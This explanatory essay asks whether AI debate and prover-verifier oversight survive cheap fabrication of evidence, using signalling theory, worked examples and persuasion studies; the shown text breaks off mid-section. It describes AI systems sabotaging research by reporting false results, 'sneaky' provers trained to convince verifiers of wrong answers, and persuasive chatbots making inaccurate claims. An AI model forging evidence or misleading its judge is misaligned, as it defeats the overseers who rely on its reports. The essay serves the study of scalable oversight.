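# Does AI debate still work as oversight when convincing evidence is cheap to fabricate?

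## Debate, prover-verifier games and the argument that cheap evidence breaks them

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to assess directly. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and the verdict decides which of them is rewarded in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A related method, the prover-verifier game, trains a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Both address the problem of scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

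Buhl and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, consider an AI company that uses a system to do AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The system could sabotage the research by reporting false results, and its supervisors cannot redo all of the work to check. During training, a second system of similar ability looks for faults in the first one's answers, and a human judge rules between them. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for a system's safety on this basis. Researchers have nonetheless begun to train models this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger model.

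In both debate and prover-verifier games, the judge has to decide what to believe from parties that may gain by deceiving it. A common objection is that this cannot work once AI can produce persuasive arguments and false evidence with very little effort. The objection draws on signalling theory from economics and biology, and is hard to assess without some of that theory's vocabulary.

### A sender, a receiver and a used car

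*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) sets out the standard game between a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something the receiver does not, which theorists call the sender's type. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver sees it and acts, and each gets a payoff that depends on the type, the signal and the action.

Their example is the sale of a used car. The owner knows whether the car is a "peach" (a good one) or a "lemon" (a bad one), but the buyer does not. All owners want a high price, while the buyer wants to pay no more than the car is worth, so the owner of a lemon has a reason to mislead. The owner cannot prove the car's quality directly but can offer a warranty covering all repairs for up to four months.

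An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The owner picks the best warranty given how buyers respond to each one. Buyers respond as well as they can given what they infer from each warranty. They use Bayes' rule, so the probability that a car with a given warranty is a peach is the share of peaches among all cars with that warranty.

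Suppose that half the cars are peaches, and that buyers pay $8,000 for a car they believe is a peach and $5,000 for one they believe is a lemon, ignoring the value of the warranty itself. Each month of warranty costs the owner of a lemon $1,000 in expected repairs, and the owner of a peach $100. Suppose also that buyers accept only a four-month warranty as the mark of a peach. The owner of a peach offers the warranty, spending $400 to gain $3,000, but the owner of a lemon doesn't, because the same gain would cost $4,000. Buyers' beliefs are therefore correct, and nobody has a reason to change. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types send different signals and the receiver can tell them apart.

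If repairs on lemons fall to $200 a month, a four-month warranty costs a lemon's owner $800, against the same $3,000 gain, and no available warranty is long enough to deter him. Every car can then end up with the same four-month warranty. Buyers still know only that half the cars are peaches, so they pay the average price of $6,500. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it. There are also mixed cases, in which only some lemons imitate peaches.

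Pooling can also drive good cars out of the market. If the owners of peaches would rather keep their cars than sell them for $6,500, only lemons remain, and the price drops to $5,000 once buyers realise this. The economist George Akerlof described this collapse in 1970, and Michael Spence analysed a remedy, signalling. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) surveys the work for which each won a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics. Signalling works only if the cost of the signal differs enough between senders. If a month of warranty cost $1,000 for peaches and lemons alike, buyers could not use it to tell them apart, however high that cost was.

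### How a debate runs

In a debate the debaters are the senders and the judge is the receiver. Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

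The judge works from a plainly worded instruction, for example to pick whichever debater made the most useful true statement.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, and a judge who stopped there would side with him because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A full comparison of the two places would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and much else, but the debate follows a single line of argument, on the theory that two strong opponents will steer towards the deciding point. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching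 two experts play Go, who can count the score at the end even though they couldn't have found the moves.

Training repeats this over many questions and rewards the winner each time, so the debaters learn whatever wins. Afterwards the developers can stop at the second step and use the answer. The method is therefore only as good as the match between what wins and what is true. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates their theoretical reason for optimism, which is that a judge with modest computing power can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds may grow with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of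 memory, even if solving them directly would take an astronomically long time.

### How a prover-verifier game runs

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a game in which a trusted but limited verifier judges the messages of a powerful, untrusted prover. Unlike debate, the game has no exchange of rebuttals. The prover argues for a particular answer whether or not it is correct, so its messages help the verifier only as far as the verifier can check them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a version with language models and grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a larger prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" role for correct, convincing solutions and the "sneaky" role for wrong, convincing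 ones. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solving to a separate model and has a "faithful" and a "sneaky" translator write up correct and incorrect answers as proofs.

Kirchner and colleagues define success as completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same class wrote it. Debate theorists use the same terms. In debate, completeness means that a true claim can win if its defender argues well, and soundness means that a false claim loses with high probability whatever its defender does.

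### Three costs of one forged report

Talk of "the cost of lying" can conflate several different things, and an example with one forged document is enough to distinguish them. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the water from a village well is safe to drink. One says it is and shows the judge a laboratory report with a lead reading far below the legal limit. The debater made up the report, and no laboratory ever tested the water.

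The fabrication cost is the time and effort needed to produce this one false item so that it looks sound, with a letterhead, a sample number, a table of readings and a signature. A human forger has to know what such reports look like and work on the details, whereas a language model can write one in seconds. Data files from laboratory machines can be falsified too. Collins (2026), in *Researchers used AI-assisted code to undetectably tamper with data*, reported that researchers had altered computerised scans of DNA evidence from widely used crime-lab machines without leaving a detectable trace.

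The refutation cost is the effort the opposing debater needs to find the flaw and point to it. If the report gives a sampling date two months before anyone dug the well, the opponent needs one careful reading and one sentence. A longer table of measurements may give a forger away in other ways. *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?* (Igiogbe, 2026) gives the example of Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many real-world collections begin with a one and only about 5% with a nine. Someone who invents figures and spreads the first digits evenly will break this pattern. However, the law does not apply to every dataset, and a forger who knows about it can try to imitate the pattern.

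The checking cost is the time and money the judge spends to find out whether the report is genuine. Without the opponent's help, the judge might have to contact the laboratory or pay for a new test and wait for the result. Once the opponent has pointed out the two dates, the judge only has to compare them.

AI can make evidence almost effortless to fabricate without making a new water test any easier to run. It may also make refutation easier, because the opponent is an AI system too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models produced outputs that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. However, a sufficiently careful forgery may contain no internal flaw. The opponent can then only ask for a new test, which is impossible if someone has since filled in the well. Irving and colleagues recognised this difficulty, writing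 that when debaters show the judge part of a larger body of material, debate works only if what they show "cannot be a lie". In their example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever uncovers it.

### The argument in four steps

Economists have mostly raised this worry about people. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, signals of talent are credible insofar as they take different amounts of knowledge and effort to produce, and generative AI makes them much easier to produce. The study mentions commentators who forecast an "epistemic apocalypse" as a result. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened on a large online labour platform once job applications became easy to write.

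The models give similar results, but under more conditions. In the pure signalling model of *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, generative AI can make high-quality messages harder to tell from the rest. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, considers an employer who reads a cover letter without knowing how the applicant produced it. AI helps weaker applicants more, which narrows the gap between them and stronger ones. A slightly better letter may no longer set a strong applicant apart, and if a much better one takes more effort than the recognition is worth, strong and weak applicants may send the same letter. The employer can rely instead on evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as supervised work trials, but only to the extent that there is capacity to run them. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find that a separating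 equilibrium survives even when people can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. In education, however, where the submitted work has no value of its own, the benefit of separation disappears for everyone as the price of that output approaches zero.

The LessWrong post *briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* raises the same worry about AI debate itself. It argues that a false idea can be short and attractive, while the explanation of why it is false might fill a slim textbook, and every page gives the dishonest side more to dispute. One commenter expects that on complex questions, a sufficiently capable debater could convince a human of a falsehood about as easily as of the truth.

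Put as an argument, the worry has four steps:

1. Communication between parties in conflict is honest only if lying costs more than telling the truth.
2. AI brings the cost of lying near zero.
3. Debate and prover-verifier games rely on that cost.
4. So they stop working.

The conclusion follows only if "cost" means the same thing throughout. In the second premise it most naturally means the fabrication cost, since language models have plainly reduced that. In the first it could also mean what a liar stands to lose, and a debater whose lie is exposed loses the round however easy the lie was to make.

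Signalling theorists would reject the usual form of the first premise, that a signal has to be costly to be honest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows that an honest signal can be free at equilibrium, or even benefit its sender. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

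Empirical researchers would dispute parts of the second. Bo Cowgill, who co-wrote the study of hiring and entrepreneurship, says in a podcast episode also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI narrows the differences between signals in some settings and reveals skill more clearly in others.

Complexity theorists would reject the third. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove for one class of problems that an opponent who follows their protocol defeats a false claim with overwhelming probability, whatever strategy the claim's defender uses. The proof does not assume that lies are hard to make, but it does assume that a human judge can answer the simplest questions at the end of the debate.

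## When the cost of a signal keeps it honest

The belief that a signal must burden its sender to be honest comes largely from biology. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi tried to explain why a peahen can rely on a peacock's tail as a sign of his quality. Every male gains by looking healthy, whether or not he is, so females would soon learn nothing from a display that any male could grow. Zahavi argued that the tail is reliable because it is a burden. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how biologists first dismissed this idea and then accepted it, and argues that they accepted it for the wrong reasons.

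Zahavi treated the tail as a test. A long tail makes survival harder, so weak males that grow one tend to die before they can breed, and a male that survives with one has shown that he is strong. Zahavi called this the handicap principle. He later extended it to every kind of signal, even those between the cells of one body, and argued that waste makes a signal believable because only an animal with plenty to spare can be wasteful.

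Zahavi's account was poorly received at first. The biologist John Maynard Smith objected that a choosy female's sons inherit the burden along with their father's good qualities, and that the benefit might not outweigh the harm. Three early mathematical models did not support it. Richard Dawkins remarked that by the same logic, evolution should favour males with only one leg and one eye.

Alan Grafen's 1990 model changed most biologists' minds. In it, each male chooses how much to invest in his display, and the same increase costs a weak male more than a strong one. At equilibrium, better males display more and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that honest signals are necessarily costly and wasteful, and that Zahavi had been right. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi, and Dawkins revised his view in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

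Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own equations. The equations require the marginal cost of display, meaning the added cost of displaying a little more, to differ between strong and weak males. They do not determine an honest male's total cost. Grafen got a positive total because he separately assumed that the worst males have no cost. Males in his model display because it brings them mates, despite the cost, and weak males don't imitate strong ones because the cost would exceed the benefit. Zahavi had suggested something similar in a two-page letter of 1977, writing that a signal might work "with very small cost".

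### The same model in economics

Michael Spence published a nearly identical model in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), 17 years before Grafen. In his model, an employer cannot tell how productive applicants will be but can see how much education they have. People often summarize his argument incompletely as "education is valuable because it is hard".

In this example, workers in Group I produce 1, workers in Group II produce 2, and education does not affect productivity. Getting *y* units of education costs a Group I worker *y*, in money and effort, but a Group II worker only *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units belongs to Group II, so it pays those workers 2 and everyone else 1.

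A member of Group I can earn 1 without education or keep 2 − *y*\* after acquiring *y*\*, so he stays uneducated if *y*\* is more than 1. A member of Group II can earn 1 without education or keep 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, so he acquires it if *y*\* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore confirms the employer's belief. At a threshold of 1.5, a Group I worker who acquired the education would keep only 0.5, while a Group II worker keeps 1.25.

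Spence calls it a critical assumption that signalling costs are "negatively correlated with productive capability". The car warranty worked for the same reason.

The education example also shows that a more expensive signal need not convey more information. A threshold of 1.9 costs able workers more than a threshold of 1.1, but the employer learns the same thing from each. Signaling can even leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. With the threshold at 1.5, Group I gets 1 and Group II keeps 1.25 after the cost of education.

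### Honest signals that cost nothing

If signals stay honest because exaggerating costs more than telling the truth, honest signals might cost nothing. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme example. Suppose an animal can claim any level of quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it claims more. Every animal then claims exactly its true quality, and receivers believe it. The penalty for exaggerating keeps the animals honest even though none of them incurs it.

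Real penalties are rarely so abrupt, so Lachmann and colleagues also prove a version with smooth costs. Write *q* for the sender's true quality and *q′* for any other quality it might claim. Let *H* be the benefit the sender gets from the receiver's response, and *D* the cost of making the claim. Honesty is stable if, for every false claim *q′*:

*H*(claim *q*) − *D*(claim *q*) ≥ *H*(claim *q′*) − *D*(claim *q′*)

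They show that *D* can be as close to zero as one likes for honest claims, as long as it rises steeply enough just above the sender's true quality.

The inequality compares two payoffs, so adding the same amount to both sides changes nothing. Honesty would be just as stable if we charged every sender of a given quality the same fee, or paid them the same bonus, whatever they claimed. This is the intuition behind the 2023 proof by Számadó and colleagues that honest signals can be free or even profitable. They split the function linking a signal to its costs and benefits into three parts: the cost to an honest sender, a slope that makes the honest signal the best available choice, and a curvature that makes any departure from it worse. In models where costs and benefits add up, only the slope and curvature affect stability. In models where they multiply, the three parts are no longer independent,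 but honest signals can still be free or profitable. Such proofs don't establish that a population will reach an honest equilibrium. The same game may also have partly or wholly dishonest equilibria, and senders and receivers may settle into one of those.

Penn and Számadó (2021) complain in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* that the handicap principle led a generation of biologists to measure the costs of honest signals, when they should have measured marginal costs and benefits. Signals can also stay honest when the costs are the same for every animal but the benefits differ. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so begging that is equally risky for both may be worthwhile only for the hungry chick. Bergstrom and Lachmann found in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* that among relatives, who share some interests, honest signals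 can have no cost and leave all participants better off than costly ones.

Számadó co-wrote most of these critiques, and not everyone in the field accepts them. The 2023 paper quotes theorists who still regard costly signalling as the ultimate explanation of honesty, and physical limits on what an animal can fake as one way of achieving it. Some of the disagreement is over terminology. Számadó and colleagues note that economists call a model "costly signalling" if its payoffs include a cost term, whereas biologists usually mean the handicap principle. They also cite measurements in which the peacock's train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster, which casts doubt on the peacock as an example of the handicap principle.

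The first premise of the argument against debate would be more plausible if it were reworded to require that a would-be liar expect to lose more by lying than he gains. The loss may come from the effort of producing the lie or from what others do afterwards.

### Peacocks and sparrows

Lachmann and colleagues illustrate the two sources of loss with two birds. A peacock's tail advertises his genetic quality, which shows only later, and unreliably, in the health of his offspring. A peahen cannot check that quality when she chooses a mate, and she cannot punish a male who turns out to have exaggerated. If anything deters weak males from exaggerating, it must be the cost of growing and carrying the tail.

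Male house sparrows, by contrast, have black bibs that indicate how well they fight. A bib takes almost nothing to produce. Rivals can test it by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs overstate their strength, so the penalty for cheating comes from the receivers. Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals will use signals that take little to produce where the parties' interests coincide or where the receiver can verify the claim, and more demanding signals elsewhere.

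The difference matters when signals become easier to make. If the difficulty of making a signal is what deters cheats, every sender gains by finding an easier way to make it, and a series of such discoveries could destroy the system. Generative AI is one such discovery for anyone who treats a careful report or a well-written letter as proof of effort. A sparrow cannot make cheating less dangerous in the same way, because its rivals decide whether to attack. But rivals respond to the bib they think they saw, so if sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights too.

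Spence made a related observation about job applicants. They enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth, so signalling costs take the place of reputation.

### An experiment with 196 students

Most of this is theory, and signalling costs are hard to manipulate in wild animals, so Számadó and colleagues tested the rival predictions on people in their 2022 paper on condition-dependent trade-offs. Between January 2018 and January 2019, 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest played a signalling game on networked computers. Each round, the computer randomly grouped two senders with two receivers. It also made half of all senders "high-quality" and half "low-quality", using neutral colour names for the two types. Each sender chose one of two abstract symbols. A receiver saw only the symbol and decided whether to hand over a resource.

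Senders earned 1,200 Hungarian forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and everyone learned the outcome and the sender's type after each round. The students received an attendance fee plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

The experiment had nine treatments, and each group played three of them. Depending on the treatment, high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger of the two signals, sent it for free, or received a bonus of 100 forints for sending it. The experimenters separately varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one, and whether that difference depended on the sender's type. The handicap principle predicts honesty wherever high-quality senders pay a charge, while the later theory predicts it wherever the extra cost is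 lower for them than for low-quality senders.

| Extra cost of the stronger signal | Honest signals | Decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for either type | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| 1,500 forints for both types | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| 1,500 for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality senders | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

The differences between the rows are far larger than chance would produce. The amount high-quality senders paid for the stronger signal had no significant effect on honesty, which was 60.3% when they paid a charge, 57.0% when the signal was free and 59.4% when they received a bonus. Contrary to the handicap principle, honesty was highest in the treatment that combined a bonus with unequal extra costs. In that treatment, a high-quality sender received 300 forints for the weaker signal and 100 for the stronger one,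 so sending the stronger signal meant giving up 200 forints even though it was profitable.

The results moved in the direction the theory predicts, but players never reached a full separating equilibrium. When the extra costs were unequal, over 90% of low-quality senders ended up using the weaker signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the stronger one. Receivers were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Players also took turns in every role, which may have made them more inclined to be honest than opponents with fixed interests would be.

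The design limits the comparison in two ways. The charge and the bonus differed by only 200 forints, a sixth of the prize, so a much larger charge might still have had an effect. And in the treatments where the stronger signal cost everyone an extra 1,500 forints, more than the prize was worth, neither type could profit from sending it. The experiment did not test an equal extra cost that both types could afford.

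### What happens when every signal becomes 20 times cheaper

The theory has a consequence that conflicts with the usual worry about AI. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any sender, and the receiver believes anyone who sends enough of a signal. Each unit of the signal costs a low-type sender 12 and a high-type sender 4.

To deter the low type, the required signal must cost him at least 10, so it must be at least 10/12 of a unit, or about 0.83. Sending that much costs the high type only 10/12 × 4 = 3.33 and leaves him a gain of 6.67, so the signal separates the two types.

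If a new technology divides both costs by 20, a unit costs the low type 0.60 and the high type 0.20. A signal of 0.83 units no longer deters the low type, who can fake it for 0.50. But receivers can deter the low type again by raising the standard to 10/0.60 = 16.7 units, which costs the high type 16.7 × 0.20 = 3.33, the same as before.

In general, the receiver must demand 10 divided by the low type's unit cost, so the high type's total cost is 10 times the ratio of its unit cost to the low type's. Dividing both unit costs by 20, or by 20 million, doesn't change that ratio.

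Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove a more general result for senders whose quality varies continuously. Senders lose a share of the benefit of being recognised at their true quality to the cost of signalling. If a signal's cost is its general difficulty multiplied by a factor for the individual sender, this share stays the same when signalling becomes easier or harder for everyone, and when the stakes rise or fall. When the difficulty changes, each sender switches to a new signal that costs as much as the old one did.

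The share of the benefit that senders waste on signalling depends on how much less signalling costs better senders. When rewards and costs follow simple power laws, Frankel and Kartik find that this share is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived quality and σ measures how quickly the sender's cost advantage grows with true quality. If both equal 1, senders waste half the benefit, and raising σ to 2 cuts that to a third. Frankel and Kartik apply this to university admissions, where making an entrance exam easier or harder for all candidates may change how much they study without changing the share of the benefit they waste.

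### Two ways for separation to collapse

So cheap signals do not by themselves make honest senders indistinguishable from dishonest ones. Separation can still fail, for either of two reasons.

One is that the two types' costs move closer together. If the low type's unit cost stays at 0.60 and the high type's rises from 0.20 to 0.54, the required signal is still 16.7 units, but the high type now pays 9 to send it and has a net gain of only 1. If the two costs become equal, the high type pays 10, the whole benefit of being believed, and has no reason to signal. The costs converge when a technology helps weak senders more than strong ones, as in the model of AI-written cover letters mentioned earlier.

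Separation remains an equilibrium until honest senders' cost advantage disappears, but they are left with less and less as it shrinks. Suppose half of all senders are high types. If nobody signalled, receivers would treat everyone as average, and a high type would get 5. Once his signalling costs exceed half the low type's, he would be better off if nobody signalled.

The other reason is a limit on what the receiver can perceive. Suppose the unit costs are again 0.60 and 0.20, so the high type keeps his threefold advantage, but the receiver cannot distinguish 5 units from any larger number. A low type can send 5 units at a cost of 3 and gain 10 if the receiver believes him. The high type would willingly send 16.7 units, but the receiver would not notice the extra 11.7.

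If half the senders are high types, everyone can end up sending 5 units and receiving the average reward of 5. The low type still has a net gain of 2, so he has no reason to stop. This is a pooling equilibrium, even though the cost ratio is unchanged.

Frankel and Kartik rule this out by assuming that costs rise without limit as the signal grows. A sender can then always find a signal that is too costly for a worse sender to imitate, provided the receiver can see it. With a ceiling on the signal, the level of the cost does matter. At the original unit cost of 12, faking 5 units would cost the low type 60, so the ceiling would make no difference. The types still separate as the low type's unit cost falls from 12 to 2, but not when it falls below 2.

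| Situation | Unit cost, low type | Unit cost, high type | Units needed | Cost to high type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 12 | 4 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| Both costs divided by 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 16.7 | 3.33 |
| High type's advantage nearly gone | 0.60 | 0.54 | 16.7 | 9.00 |
| Both costs divided by 20, ceiling of 5 units | 0.60 | 0.20 | 16.7, but the receiver sees only 5 | No separation |

### Which of these describes a judge with limited time

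Suppose the signal in the dispute over the village well is a stack of documents, such as laboratory reports, field notes, photographs of the sampling and emails between technicians. The debater with the true claim can copy them from existing files. A forger has to invent each one and make it fit the others, which takes him three times as much work. When documents were slow to forge, one good report might have been enough. Now that forging is faster, the judge should demand 17. If she has time to read only five, that limit puts a ceiling on the signal, and she can't demand enough documents to deter a forger.

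Giving the judge more time helps when the problem is how many documents she can read. If she can read 20, she can again require 17, which would cost more to forge than the lie is worth. But if forgery becomes another ten times cheaper, she needs 167, and no realistic amount of reading time will keep up for long. If forged and honest documents cost the same, a cost ratio of one, extra reading time would not help at all, because requiring more documents would raise both sides' costs equally.

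The ratio depends on the debaters and may also be unfavourable. In debate training the opponents are usually copies or near-copies of one model, so neither has the advantage in skill that Spence's able workers have. Any difference in effort has to come from the claims themselves, such as the existence of real records for the true one. That advantage matters little when a model can write the evidence for either side in a minute. A judge who treats volume, polish or apparent effort as a sign of truth is therefore vulnerable on both counts, and the worry about easy fabrication is justified for her.

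But a debate can also impose the sparrow's kind of cost by penalizing the loser. Let the winner of a round gain 10 points and the loser lose 10. Suppose a false claim has an 80% chance of losing because the opponent exposes it, and a true claim has a 10% chance of losing because the judge makes a mistake. Before production costs, a debater loses 6 points on average with the false claim and gains 8 with the true one, so honesty is better by 14. If forging the evidence costs 3 points more than copying real records, the advantage is 17. When AI removes that extra cost, the advantage falls back to 14, and lying is still a bad strategy.

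The result changes if the judge is so overloaded that true and false claims are equally likely to lose. Honesty then has an advantage only because forgery costs 3 more, and it loses that advantage once AI removes the extra cost.

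## How cheap persuasion has become, and what it did to job applications

The second premise of the argument against debate is that lying takes almost no effort with AI. A liar has to produce a false claim and then get someone to believe it. AI has made producing text far easier, but it has reduced the effort of changing someone's mind much less. The best evidence on how readers respond comes from an online job market where applicants could suddenly have AI write their cover letters.

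### The price of machine output

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question, or $4 for ten thousand. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

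Roodman and Bye warn that these figures are not exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics contest to as much as a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, and that the price of these probably falls much more slowly. A forger who only needs text that looks sound can skip most of them.

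### What it costs to change a mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. When the researchers questioned one model's participants again a month later, over a third of the effect remained.

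Persuasive models don't have to be large or expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With this help, a small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which was at least as large as the effect of a far larger version of GPT-4o without it.

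In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points and a video advertisement by 13.5. However, the videos lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation included seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

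Outside an experiment, few people will give a political chatbot that much attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes the cost of reaching voters in its simulations. It estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. Limited attention gives voters some protection that a debate judge lacks, because her job is to read the whole exchange.

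### More claims, more of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the listener's views and background added less than one point.

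The researchers then used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings:

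| | Average across conditions | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

On these averages, a listener would hear six or seven false claims in the most persuasive conversations, and about one in an ordinary conversation.

The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models may simply make more mistakes when they produce more claims. The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

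A fact-heavy style doesn't always help, either. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same instruction slightly increased three models' effects but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17 percentage points to 13.

Nobody argued against the chatbots in any of these experiments. The experiments therefore resemble consultancy, the baseline in debate research, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. They show how vulnerable a judge would be if she heard only one side and took the number of facts as a sign of truth.

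### Do readers discount cheap text?

Experiments suggest that readers don't give an argument less weight when they know a machine wrote it, whereas buyers stop paying extra for a warranty once they know that any owner can afford one. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policy proposals moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labeling the author as an AI rather than a human made no significant difference.

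In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of warning on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. People who received no warning moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, and moved 6.3 points.

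The plain notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI, including 98–99% of the group that got no warning. People who had read the chatbot's instructions argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing the chatbot's aim from the effect of knowing its method or knowing that it had been told to hide the aim.

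A debate judge knows from the start that both debaters are trying to win, so she is closest to the third group. But people can be persuaded even when they expect it. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an election experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, although participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

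General suspicion also does little to help a judge choose between two debaters. If she halves the weight of every argument, the stronger-looking one still wins. She needs a feature that distinguishes true arguments from false ones. Employers used to distinguish between applicants in a similar way, by how carefully they wrote their applications.

### Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT near the middle of that period. In April 2023, the platform gave paying members a button that wrote proposals for them. Employers could not see who had used it.

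Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job description and understood the task. The criteria about the specific job counted double, but a proposal got no credit for them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. The researchers measured effort as the time from a worker's first click on the job to the application.

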